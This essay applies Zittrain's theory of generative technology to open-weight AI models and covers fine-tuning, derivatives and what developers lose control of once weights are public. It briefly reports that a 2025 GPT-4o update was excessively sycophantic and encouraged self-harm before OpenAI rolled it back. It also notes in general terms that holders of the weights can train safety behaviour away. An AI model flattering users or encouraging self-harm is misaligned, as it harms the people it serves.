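# Generativity and open-weight AI models: what Zittrain's theory explains and what governance can still control

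## What changes when a developer releases a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. ChatGPT and Claude, the systems most people know, instead run on hosted models, which stay on machines the developer controls and which people use over the internet. Publishing weights is still common. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than three million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn survey.

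In the 2000s the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described the personal computer and the internet as "generative", meaning that large, varied and uncoordinated audiences could extend them in ways their makers had not planned. Whether open-weight models are generative too, and what anyone can still control if they are, depends on what the developer gives the public when it releases the weights.

### What a download contains

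To run a language model, software converts text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights start out random, so the output does too. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the result is a fixed list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the wider word "parameters" for these numbers in its glossary, but in everyday use "weights" covers the whole list.

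Developers use further training, known as safety training, to make a model refuse dangerous requests. This behavior, like the model's knowledge of French or chemistry, is spread across the weights, so nobody can open the file and find the line that produces it.

The download consists mostly of these numbers, stored in a set of large files. It also includes small files containing a description of how the layers connect, a table for converting text into tokens, usually a licence, and a "model card" that documents the model's purpose, test results and limits. Free software loads the files and does the calculation.

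Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, a listing based on Amazon's own documentation, gives its size as 2.22 terabytes, 1.17 terabytes or 626 gigabytes, depending on how precisely each parameter is stored. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the model takes up about 2.2 terabytes. Using 8 bits halves that, and using 4 bits reduces it to a little over a quarter, because the 4-bit format also has to store some scaling numbers.

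Even the smallest Ergo is far too big for an ordinary computer, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Most downloads are of much smaller models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey, among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion for 1%. A billion parameters at 16 bits each take up two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because automated systems can fetch the same small model repeatedly.

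### What a person can do with the weights

The simplest thing to do with released weights is to run the model as it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the advantages: no data goes back to the provider, the only running cost is computing, and the provider cannot later change or retire the model.

Suppose a firm of eight people repairs commercial refrigerators. Its technicians write terse notes on site, and somebody in the office spends every evening turning them into reports for customers. The firm has fifteen years of these notes and reports. They contain customers' addresses and door codes that it would rather not send to another company, so it downloads a small open-weight model to an office computer. The model's first reports are fluent but in the wrong style, and it misreads the firm's abbreviations.

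So the firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. Somebody assembles two thousand pairs of notes and reports. A program feeds in each note, compares the model's draft with the report the firm sent, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The original training used the same procedure on far more data. For a small model, fine-tuning may take a few hours on one good graphics card. The firm now has a model that writes its reports, and the original developer does not know it exists.

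A common shortcut makes fine-tuning cheaper still. Instead of changing a whole grid of weights *W*, the program leaves *W* alone and learns a correction to add to it, built by multiplying two thin grids *B* and *A*:

*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the correction needs 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The firm can keep the correction as a small separate file or add it to *W* permanently.

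Fine-tuning and merging are two ways to make a derivative, a model made from another model. If two people have fine-tuned the same base model, one for repair reports and one for Portuguese, a third person can merge the results by combining their weights. The simplest method is to average the weights number by number. The merged model may have some of both skills. Merging does not always work, but it needs no training data and very little computing.

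Compression makes a model smaller so that it runs on cheaper machines. The usual method, which produced Ergo's three file sizes, is to store each weight with fewer bits and accept some loss of accuracy. Developers often publish compressed copies themselves, and outsiders make more. One of the largest sources of derivatives on Hugging Face is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models, either compressed or ready for fine-tuning.

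Republishing turns private tinkering into an ecosystem. The refrigerator firm could upload its model, and a competitor in another country could download it, fine-tune it again and upload the result. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer survey, reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. By the autumn survey, the total had passed 170,000. Most probably matter very little, since 85.6% of all public models on Hugging Face in the summer had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

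### Open-weight, open-source and hosted models

News reports often call any downloadable model "open source", which Hall calls an imprecise shorthand in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than weights. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer must also provide the training code, whatever training data it can legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. Few developers do this. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the data recipe that the definition requires, though a Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

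Someone who has only a model's weights can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or directly check what went into it. This hardly matters to the refrigerator firm, but it would immediately hinder a researcher trying to trace the origin of a bias.

The difference between open-weight and hosted models depends on who holds a copy. The same model can be offered both ways. Amazon, for example, serves Ergo from its own data centres to customers who prefer to pay by use, and also lets anyone download it. Amazon can monitor and restrict use of its own service, but not of the downloaded copies. Other companies can host an open-weight model themselves, and they can then monitor or cut off the users of their services.

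### What the developer gives up

Every request to a hosted model, and every reply, passes through machines the developer runs. The developer can therefore monitor use, with software that scans for signs of fraud or malware and staff who investigate the accounts it flags. It can ask users to identify themselves before giving them access, and it can ban them. When someone finds a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, the developer can add a filter or retrain the model, and every user gets the fix whether or not they want it. If the problems are serious enough, the developer can withdraw the model altogether.

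AISI writes that these options are "lost permanently" once the weights are public. The developer cannot monitor a copy on a private machine, and its user has no account to close. A developer can publish filters with the weights, but they are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them switched off. Safety training is part of the weights, but people who have the weights can remove it with further training. The developer can still publish a better version, though as Tse and colleagues note, that helps only those who choose to adopt it.

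*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two models from the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model that many people used through ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users far too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Users did not have to install anything, or even know about the problem, because the company changed which model answered them.

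OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues report is downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month. OpenAI had no equivalent way to roll back that release. It could have made the model harder to find by taking down its own page and asking others to do the same, but existing copies would have kept working, and their owners could have shared them.

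This comparison concerns the options open to OpenAI, not two equivalent failures. Casper and colleagues do not report that gpt-oss-120b had a fault like GPT-4o's, or that OpenAI ever wanted to withdraw it. Hosting lets a developer correct a model after release, but it does not guarantee good behaviour. The faulty GPT-4o update reached the public before OpenAI reversed it, and users can also use prompts to get around a hosted model's safeguards.

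Derivatives make the loss of that second chance more serious. Each one is a separate set of files, so repairing the original does not repair the models that others have built on it. If Alibaba published a corrected version of a flawed Qwen model, the maker of each derivative would have to notice, decide that the flaw mattered, and redo the fine-tuning or merging on the new base. Many would not bother, and some would have moved on to other projects. Casper and colleagues add that when a model has passed through several hands, often in several countries, it is harder to work out who is accountable for any harm it causes.

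Releasing weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer can open a hosted model at any time. On 23 October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, was available only through the company's own service, with a promise to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise and put the weights on Hugging Face, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In the twelve days between the announcement and the release, Moonshot could still have altered the model for everyone or cancelled the release, but it could do neither once the weights were out.

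The same permanence is a large part of what users want. The refrigerator firm can build its evening routine around a model because no supplier can change it overnight, raise its price or shut it down. Amazon (2026) gave a similar reason for releasing Ergo, saying customers had told the company that open weights put them in control. A developer probably could not keep a reliable way to recall a model without reducing that assurance.

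### Who releases the leading models

Most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from China. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December and Ergo first among American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the first hosted model to reach its score, and Ergo was about six months behind. The other prominent Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Outside China, the chipmaker Nvidia and the French company Mistral publish large models.

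Use follows a similar pattern, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models. Hall, citing Mozilla, reports that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

National labels can mislead, however, because a model released in one country may be derived from another country's model. According to Hugging Face's summer survey, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips.

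## What did Zittrain mean by a generative technology?

People were extending personal computers without the makers' involvement decades before the refrigerator firm could do the same with a language model. Zittrain set out his theory of why this mattered, and why it might not last, in a 2006 law review article and a 2008 book, both about PCs and the internet.

Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, defined generativity as a technology's overall capacity to produce "unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated ...". The changes have to come from outsiders, without the maker asking for them. A company therefore does not make its technology generative by releasing excellent new products of its own every year.

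Two years later, in Chapter 4 of *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*, Zittrain (2008) reworded the definition as a capacity for "unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences". He no longer required contributors to be uncoordinated, allowing that they might work together. The new word "unfiltered" shifted the emphasis to the absence of anyone screening contributions. He also made generativity partly social, since it depends on how far users see themselves as participants and not just as customers.

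### The five factors

The 2006 article lists four factors that make a technology generative, and the book adds a fifth.

Leverage is the extent to which a thing enables jobs that would otherwise be impossible or not worth the effort. A lever does this for lifting, a band saw for cutting and an alphabet for making words. A sharp knife has more leverage than a dull one. Many specialised tools have a lot of leverage, so leverage alone does not make something generative.

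Adaptability covers the range of uses a technology already has and how easily people can modify it to add more. A plowshare helps a farmer plant many kinds of seed, but it has no advantage as a doorstop. Paper is more adaptable because people can write on it or wrap fish in it. In 2006, Zittrain used the Swiss Army knife as an example of a more generative tool. In the book he stressed uses that nobody had foreseen, which counted against the knife because its makers planned all its blades and gadgets, and many are good for only one job.

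Ease of mastery is how easily a broad range of people can learn to use and adapt a technology. Few people can fly an aeroplane and fewer can safely modify one, but small children can fold a paper aeroplane. People can benefit from a technology without fully mastering it. Anybody can start using a pencil within moments, even though drawing like Leonardo takes talent and a lifetime of practice.

Accessibility is how easily people can get a technology and the tools and information they need to build on it. High prices, taxes, regulation and trade secrecy reduce it. Zittrain rated paper as highly accessible, planes as hardly accessible and cars as somewhere in between. Learning to drive may be easy, but cars are expensive, and a government can take away a driving licence and enforce the ban fairly cheaply.

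Transferability, the factor he added in 2008, is how easily one person's changes can pass to others, especially to people with less skill. His example of low transferability is a hobbyist's electronics kit. If someone wires the parts into a new appliance, a friend who wants the same one has to wire another kit by hand. A computer program, by contrast, can reach tens of millions of machines in moments.

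These factors can make up for one another to some extent. A system that is hard to master may still be generative if a small but varied group of skilled people share their work with everyone else. Usually, though, a serious weakness in one factor makes the whole system much less generative. Lego bricks are adaptable and easy to master, but people can only build small plastic objects from them. Zittrain gave no formula for combining the factors, and he expected people to disagree about particular examples. He also didn't think generative tools were always better. A Swiss Army knife is handy on a camping trip but is a fairly poor knife, and an appliance designed for one job is often safer and easier to use.

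### The PC, the internet and the hourglass

The maker of an adding machine or a coffee maker builds the instructions into the hardware, and nobody can easily change them after it leaves the factory. A PC keeps instructions separate from hardware, so its owner can load a new program at any time. Zittrain traced the PC's generativity to this separation. The operating system, the basic software that manages the machine, added leverage and ease of mastery. A programmer could tell it to print a page without knowing how to send data to each type of printer. Early PC manufacturers also published the documentation that outside programmers needed and included programming languages with their machines.

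Zittrain pictured hardware, operating system and applications as an hourglass. Cheap hardware is the wide bottom, and applications such as games and word processors, which anyone can write, are the wide top. The operating system is the narrow waist, which changes slowly and gives everyone else something stable to build on.

Zittrain borrowed the image of an hourglass from the internet, which has cables and radio links at the bottom, applications such as e-mail and the web at the top, and Internet Protocol, a set of rules for packaging data and moving it to the right place, at the waist. Because the protocol assumes so little about what lies above or below it, outsiders could add wireless access points without changing it, and developers can write a messaging program without knowing whether people will connect by modem or broadband. Its designers kept the waist simple on purpose. Slee (2009),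 reviewing *The Future of the Internet and How To Stop It*, calls this policy of leaving out of the network anything that users can take care of themselves the "procrastination principle".

A system can be generative even if its source code is secret. Microsoft did not let outsiders rewrite Windows, but it provided interfaces that let their software control nearly every part of the machine, including its disks, cameras and printers. Someone who disliked how Windows did something could usually write an application that did it differently. Zittrain therefore counted Windows as highly generative, and thought the argument over whether users should be able to modify an operating system's source code was secondary.

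The opposite case was TiVo, a digital video recorder. It ran on Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read and change, but it was nearly impossible to run any software on the box except what TiVo had chosen. The product was not generative, even though its underlying code was open. In both cases, Zittrain looked at whether outsiders could get their own software running on machines that other people owned.

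He also thought it was a mistake to study the PC and the internet separately. In the 1980s, people who took their home computers online mostly used proprietary services such as CompuServe. Its subscribers could read the news, post messages and play simple games with one another, but CompuServe or its formal partners had to program each activity. The service had grown to almost two million subscribers by 1994, but its core functions had barely changed.

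The internet had no such gatekeeper, but ordinary Windows PCs lacked the software to connect to it, and no major company hurried to provide that software. Peter Tattam, an employee of the psychology department at the University of Tasmania, wrote and distributed Trumpet Winsock, a program that made the connection. Windows ran other people's software, and the internet accepted any device that followed its protocols, so he didn't need approval from Microsoft or anyone running the network. Microsoft later built the same function into Windows 95.

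Zittrain called the combination of PCs and the internet a "generative grid". PCs gave new software somewhere to run, and the network carried it to a mass audience who could use it without knowing how it worked. He therefore criticized some defenders of network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data equally, for protecting the network while taking the openness of the PC for granted. A neutral network does little for an inventor if the machines attached to it run only approved programs.

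### Why outsiders find uses that firms miss

Oddly, a university employee in Tasmania supplied the missing software before Microsoft did. Part of Zittrain's explanation was that firms gauge demand by looking at what people already do. The advantage of a spreadsheet over an adding machine is obvious in hindsight, but the two are different enough that a firm might not have seen it. PC users who needed a new application could also write it themselves or pay a programmer to write it. Some people wrote software for fun, some to sell, and some because they could not afford to hire anyone, so between them they tackled problems that no single company would have thought to look for.

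In the book he added reasons why established firms hold back even when they have the skill to act. He drew on the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who found that leading disk-drive makers quickly adopted improvements their existing customers wanted. But they did badly with simpler designs, often assembled from off-the-shelf parts, that at first appealed only to small and unfamiliar markets. Executives also have personal reasons to be cautious. The vice-chairman of a film studio told the researcher Andrew Currah that executives with nice cars and children in private schools did not want to risk them on new technologies.

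Users have their own problems to solve. Zittrain took this point from Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation by users and found that a fifth of mountain bikers modify their bikes. One paramedic put water-filled IV bags in his knapsack to drink through the tubes while cycling, and large manufacturers later produced a version for hikers and soldiers. Most of von Hippel's examples involve objects that are not especially generative. Zittrain added that generative systems make such tinkering easier and help the results to spread.

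Zittrain's evidence is mainly historical. IBM and Microsoft put billions of dollars into OS/2, an operating system that was later abandoned, while two students wrote Mosaic, the first graphical web browser for PCs, in three months. Such comparisons show that outsiders can beat large firms, but not how often they do, because few people remember the amateur projects that failed. Zittrain conceded that AT&T might eventually have invented the answering machine by itself, but he replied that closed products such as standalone word processors had offered far less, and had stagnated and failed as generative rivals appeared.

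Zittrain still saw a role for companies. Once hobbyists have shown that an idea works, firms can make it reliable, write help guides and bring it to a wider public. He also accepted that outside contributions may matter less in a mature field, where the remaining advances need well-funded research.

Zittrain valued participation for its own sake as well as for the inventions it produced, and he thought it could spread to people who cannot program. In 1995 the software consultant Ward Cunningham opened a website where visitors could edit one another's pages without knowing how to make a web page. He called it a wiki, and it inspired the founders of Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Zittrain calls this "recursive generativity", meaning that open technology lets people build tools that help others take part in writing, art or politics.

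Zittrain wrote that generative technologies "foment change", but the change need not be good. Their openness led to programs for copying music without permission and for getting around government censorship, and people judge these programs according to whose interests they share.

### From backwater to enclosure

Zittrain thought that the success of generative systems tends to create pressure to close them. He divided this pattern into six stages and used the internet's history to illustrate them all.

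An idea begins in a backwater, as the internet did. Its designers were mainly academic researchers and moonlighting corporate engineers, who had modest resources and little interest in controlling what people did. They released a network that was ambitious but unfinished. As Slee notes, it had no built-in security and no way to identify its users. The designers were not much worried about abuse at the time because they were also the network's users.

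In the third stage, many kinds of people contribute and use grows. In the fourth, the system succeeds beyond anyone's expectations, and its higher profile attracts still more people. The internet grew from about 60,000 computers in 1988 to more than 353 million by 2005.

Zittrain summed up the fifth stage as "There goes the neighborhood". Many newcomers do not share the early users' habit of experimenting and contributing, and some arrive to exploit the system. He described an experiment in autumn 2003 in which a researcher connected a PC to the internet and made it look like a carelessly configured mail server. Spammers found it within ten hours. After 66 hours they had tried to send 229,468 different messages through it to more than three million recipients.

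The sixth stage is a movement toward enclosure, as people try to stop the problems that popularity has brought. Zittrain described this movement as unfinished, and he wrote the book partly to prevent enclosure.

### The security dilemma

Closed networks have security problems too, but their owners can fix them. In the early 1970s, hobbyists discovered that AT&T's long-distance telephone network used a tone of 2,600 hertz to signal that a line was idle. A toy whistle that came with Cap'n Crunch cereal could produce that tone. People dialled a free number, blew the whistle to clear the line, and then dialled a number that should have cost money. AT&T stopped this by separating the signals that controlled the network from the sounds that customers sent over it.

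Zittrain (2008), in *Chapter 3*, contrasted this with the first large attack on the internet. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. It got in through a flaw in common e-mail software or by guessing passwords with the help of a list of 432 popular ones. Within a day it had infected an estimated 5 to 10% of machines on the internet. Morris said he had only wanted to count them, but errors in his code slowed many of them almost to a halt.

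The internet could not adopt AT&T's solution. Its users received programs over the same connections that brought them data, and being able to install new programs from afar was what made the grid generative. Zittrain's wider argument follows from this difference:

1. A generative computer runs code from anyone, without its manufacturer's approval.
2. Malicious code can therefore arrive by the same route as useful code, and most owners cannot tell them apart.
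3. Closing the route would keep out the useful code as well.
4. As people come to rely on their computers, and attackers find ways to make money, the damage grows.
5. Consumers begin to prefer stable machines to flexible ones.
6. Vendors sell them machines that run only approved software, and regulators welcome the extra control.
7. Outside programmers lose much of their audience, and innovation slows.

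The first three steps describe how the machines work. When Windows could not verify a program's publisher, for example, it warned people and asked whether they were sure they wanted to run it. Zittrain pointed out that most people had no sensible way to answer. If owners can let in new code without understanding it, somebody can use that freedom against them, whatever operating system they have, so he did not blame the problem on poor work by Microsoft.

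Zittrain supported the fourth step with figures as well as stories. After the Morris worm, the internet had some protection because hackers disapproved of destructive attacks, slow dial-up connections kept home computers offline most of the day, and writing viruses made no money. All three protections were fading by 2006. Reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which the US Defense Department had set up after the worm, roughly doubled each year from 1997 to 2003. The centre then announced it would stop counting because attacks had become so common. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected 90% of one kind of Microsoft server within fifteen minutes.

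The argument depends most on its fifth step, which was a prediction. Zittrain believed that consumers held the balance of power, because they buy the machines and many of them vote. As long as they were happy with open PCs, the companies and regulators that wanted more control would remain in check. He admitted that there had been strikingly few truly disruptive attacks since 1988, but he expected demand to shift anyway, partly because an infected computer is a problem today, while the benefits of openness include future inventions, which shoppers are likely to undervalue. Post, a law professor at Temple University, restated the argument and called security vulnerabilities "the crucial lever" that would make both consumers and governments demand a safer and less generative environment.

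In Part III of the book, Zittrain (2008) expected vendors to supply mostly "sterile tethered appliances", which the vendor can change or disable after sale, and web services that would be open to outsiders only conditionally, if at all. In *Law and Technology*, a short article on the book's thesis, Zittrain (2009) called the mainstream computing environment since the Apple II of 1977 an anomaly. He did not regard the open PC as the normal state to which the market would return.

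The loss in the seventh step would also affect people who never wanted to tinker. Zittrain argued that open PCs put pressure on the makers of closed products, because a newcomer could try an idea cheaply in software before building a device. Skype, which began in 2003 with $250,000 of seed funding, offered free calls between PCs, which customers could compare with telephone services. If most people owned only locked-down machines, starting such a company would cost much more, and established firms would have less reason to hurry.

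### Tempering generativity in order to keep it

Zittrain wrote that it was no longer tenable to draw "a bright line against nearly any form of increased Internet regulability". He warned fellow supporters of open systems that if they refused modest controls on the internet and the PC, frightened consumers would accept much harsher ones.

He proposed instead choosing the changes that do the least harm to the grid's generative possibilities. For example, he was willing to let internet providers screen out viruses if that helped keep PCs open, though strict defenders of neutrality opposed such screening. His other remedies included sharing information about unfamiliar programs and adjusting legal liability, and he wanted to avoid creating new central gatekeepers.

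Zittrain also thought the right amount of openness depended on how much damage people could do with a technology. He imagined a highly generative chemistry set for children, with powerful, adaptable ingredients that were easy to learn to use. An accident might injure the child or endanger the whole neighbourhood, and a more generative set would let a malicious user do more harm. He thought information technology deserved more room for experiment than the physical sciences because its misuse was less likely to hurt anyone physically. He also suggested that the good uses of explosives or laboratory cultures may be easier to identify in advance, so people have less to gain from leaving those technologies open to everyone. The internet's harmful uses, by contrast, were known exceptions that regulators could try to exclude. But he wrote in 2006 that even for the internet, the intuition that "it's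 only bits" was no longer so compelling.

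## Do open-weight models fit Zittrain's definition?

Zittrain judged Windows and TiVo by whether outsiders could get their own software running on other people's machines, and treated access to source code as secondary. He has said little about open-weight models, so applying his five factors to them extends the theory to a technology he did not have in mind.

Suppose a teacher of Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany, wants an AI conversation partner for her pupils. She could have them use a chatbot app. She could ask a friend to write a program that sends text to a hosted model and receives its replies through an API (a programming interface). Or she could download an open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and fine-tune it on Sorbian conversations. Zittrain gave no scale for his factors, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

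| Factor | GLM-5.2, downloaded | Hosted model through an API | Chatbot app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | High | High, often higher | High |
| Adaptability | Very high | High, within the provider's limits | Moderate |
| Ease of mastery | Low | Moderate | Very high |
| Accessibility | Free to download, expensive to run | Cheap to start, revocable | Cheap or free, revocable |
| Transferability | High, including changes to the model | High for programs, low for changes to the model | Low, apart from prompts |

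### The five factors, applied

The three differ little in leverage. Each could give the pupils practice at any hour, which the teacher alone could not. The hosted model may have more leverage than GLM-5.2, since the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months. But Zittrain (2008), in *The Generative Pattern*, warned that leverage without adaptability "threatens conformity". He was thinking of tools like PowerPoint templates, which keep presentations competent partly by making them alike.

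The app is more adaptable than a template because people can type anything into it. The teacher can tell it to speak only Upper Sorbian and play a shopkeeper, a use its maker probably never planned. Zittrain described something similar on CompuServe, where subscribers could discuss whatever they liked in the forums, even in one officially about pets, but had few ways to improve the underlying software. He called the forums generative at the content layer but not at the technical layer, and a chatbot app fits that description well.

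With the API, her friend can work at the technical layer too. His program can record each pupil's mistakes, look up words in a dictionary and give the entries to the model, or reject a reply that switches to German. Zittrain rated Windows on much the same basis, the applications that people built on top of it.

Building a program on top of the model works less well if the model is poor at Upper Sorbian, because the program cannot supply fluency that the weights lack. The friend can retrain a hosted model only by the methods its provider offers. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) noted that OpenAI let customers fine-tune its models through an API but restricted what they could train on and required them to put their data on its servers. The teacher can train GLM-5.2 on any data she has, by any method, for as long as she can pay for the computing.

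The order reverses for ease of mastery. Her pupils can use the app within a minute, and a programmer can call an API with a few lines of code. Fine-tuning requires assembling examples, setting up the training software and judging whether the new model is better than the old one. In *Dr. Generative*, a review of Zittrain's book, the law professors Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010) pointed out that ease of mastery always conflicts with adaptability, because a tool with fewer uses is easier to learn. Language models reduce this conflict because people can direct them in ordinary language, but changing the weights still takes specialist skills. GLM-5.2 can still fit the definition if people with these skills share what they make.

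Accessibility is harder to rate because it includes both cost and permission. Anyone with a payment card can usually start using an API for very little money. But the provider can close the account, much as a government can take away a driving licence, and enforce that decision at almost no cost. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, but like other flagship models, it is far too big to run on a laptop.

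A licence can also restrict what people do with weights they already have. Nobel and colleagues found that the licence for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. Zittrain treated such legal barriers as reducing a technology's accessibility.

The advantage of released weights is clearest in transferability. If the teacher fine-tunes GLM-5.2, she can upload the result, and a colleague can download a model that already works in the language and train it further on children's stories. Her friend can share his API program just as easily, but each new user needs an account with the provider. If he has fine-tuned the hosted model, the new weights stay on the provider's machines, so he cannot give anyone a copy.

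### Can a hosted model be generative?

It would be odd to call Windows generative but not an API on which thousands of strangers build programs. Grimmelmann and Ohm identified this problem in Zittrain's theory more than a decade before ChatGPT. Zittrain thought Google Maps was not generative enough, although its API let outsiders build new applications on the maps. Google Docs also does well on his five factors, yet his complaint about Google's central control would apply equally to it. Grimmelmann and Ohm concluded that Zittrain listed generative and non-generative things but gave no way to measure the difference.

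Zittrain's leading example of a sterile product was the original iPhone, which ran no outside applications until Apple allowed them a year and twelve days after it went on sale. Yet even that closed iPhone has been rated well on leverage, ease of mastery and, after Apple cut the price, accessibility. A chatbot app does well on the same three factors.

The best defence of Zittrain is that his definition requires "unfiltered" contributions. In an interview with Chang for *Harvard Design Magazine*, he said that people can build on a generative technology "without gatekeeping". Microsoft did not see what each Windows program did and could not ordinarily stop it. By contrast, a hosted model's provider runs the machine that answers every request. The website for Zittrain's book, *The Future of the Internet*, criticises this kind of central control over applications built on Google and Facebook,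 which the companies could have "monitored and eliminated from a central source".

Grimmelmann and Ohm doubted that this complaint was about generativity. A PC that installs its maker's updates automatically is tethered, but people can still write almost any software for it. Many satellite navigation units of the time never contacted their makers, yet nobody could modify them. On this view, a provider's power to cut people off is a serious problem of freedom and dependence, separate from whether outsiders can build things.

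The two questions overlap, because control can shape what people build. Grimmelmann and Ohm themselves suggested in a footnote that requiring approval before release harms generativity more than the power to remove applications later, since nobody sees what a rejected idea might have become. An API is usually closer to a system of later removal. The teacher's friend can try his program without submitting it for review, but the provider can refuse particular requests or shut the program down once people depend on it.

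In *The Theory of Generativity*, Post (2010) explained why this matters even when a controlled platform is flourishing. He was responding to Adam Thierer, a libertarian critic of Zittrain who had pointed to the more than 100,000 applications in Apple's App Store. Post agreed that closed platforms can produce remarkable innovation, but he argued that Apple was unlikely to sell Chinese users a tool for getting past their government's internet filters. He thought libertarians in particular should value change that nobody can control. The same reasoning applies to hosted models. Outsiders may build more with them than with open-weight models and still be unable to build what providers forbid, which includes both dangerous things and things that are merely unwelcome to the company or a government.

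Closing one layer can also help people build on another. The Apple II, Zittrain's example of a generative computer, came assembled, while buyers of the earlier Altair 8800 had to solder parts before they could program it. Grimmelmann and Ohm argued that by fixing the hardware, Apple freed hobbyists to write software. They made a similar point about programming languages. Assembly language, which is close to the processor's instructions, gives a programmer finer control than languages built from English words, but far fewer people can use it productively.

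A hosted model resembles the easier language. The provider keeps the weights and maintains the machines, so people who could never run a large model can build on one. Open-weight models have closed layers too, since most developers release the finished weights but not their training data or methods. Grimmelmann and Ohm recommended looking at generativity across a whole ecosystem, including its layers and devices and how it changes over time. For models, that means counting the person who tries an idea through an API and later moves it to an open-weight model, which a study of either product alone would miss.

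Their objection about measurement is weaker when the same model is available both as weights and through an API. Anyone who has the weights can set up an API, as Amazon does for its open-weight model Ergo, so releasing the weights keeps the uses an API allows and adds others. We can tell that outsiders can build more this way without measuring generativity on a scale. The theory helps much less in choosing between a weaker model that people can alter and a stronger one that they can only use through an API. The teacher might be better off with a hosted model that is already good at Upper Sorbian than with a downloaded one that she has to train.

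### Why weights are not source code

Nobel and colleagues argued that supporters of open-weight models overstate what the models offer when they compare them with Linux, as they often do. They were writing when Meta's Llama models were the most popular open-weight models.

A programmer can open Linux's source code, find the part that handles a printer, and change it. A model's abilities are spread across its weights, so training it to improve its Upper Sorbian may make it worse at arithmetic. Researchers can trace some behaviour to patterns inside a model, but this tells them much less than reading source code line by line would.

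The training data would help, but most developers withhold it. Nobel and colleagues gave the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. An outsider can train away the overuse but can only guess at its source. Nobel and colleagues compared finding that source to working out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake.

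Open-source software also has a way to collect improvements. Intel and AMD both write the code that makes Linux work on their processors and send it to the main project. Its maintainers can inspect, test and merge a proposed change, and then everyone who uses Linux benefits. But if the teacher sent Z.ai the altered weights of her Sorbian model, the company would have no simple way to add the new fluency to GLM-5.2 without disturbing its other abilities. Averaging the two sets of weights sometimes works, but nobody can check the result by reading it. Her conversations would probably be more useful to Z.ai than her weights, since it could include them in the training data for its next model.

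Improvements therefore return to the original model mainly as data and published methods, if at all. This seriously weakens the comparison with Linux, but it matters less to Zittrain's theory. He asked whether people could pass their changes to one another, and most Windows applications never became part of Windows. A model can also qualify even though nobody can read its weights, because few outsiders could read the Windows source code. Fine-tuning may even be easier to master than programming in one respect, because people can change how a model behaves by showing it examples, without understanding how it works.

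Nobel and colleagues also claimed, too strongly, that outsiders cannot create a true fork, an independent version that develops in its own direction. Apple created one when it built Darwin, the system underneath macOS, from existing open-source code. Nobel and colleagues wrote that someone with only a model's weights can adjust what is there but cannot change the architecture, the arrangement of its layers. But outsiders can remove layers, add new ones and train the altered model until it works again. They can also use an open-weight model's answers to train a completely different one. They still start from what the original developer's training put into the weights, and a thorough redesign soon costs so much that few of them can attempt it.

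### Dependence on the next release

Even complete openness would not remove that cost. A hobbyist can turn Linux's source code into a working system on a home computer, but anyone training a leading language model has to pay for an enormous amount of computing, even if the training data and code are available. Nobel and colleagues argued that no engineer outside Meta, however brilliant, could have built a successor to Llama 2 from its weights, because the training data was missing. The cost of computing would have stopped most engineers just as effectively.

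Outsiders can therefore modify the models they have, but they depend on a few developers for better ones. This affects hobbyists as well as companies, including the American organisations that adapt Chinese models. When a better base model appears, everyone who has adapted the old one must either keep using it or repeat the work on the new one, which Nobel and colleagues called a heavy and continuing burden. The teacher would still have her training conversations, so her second attempt should be easier.

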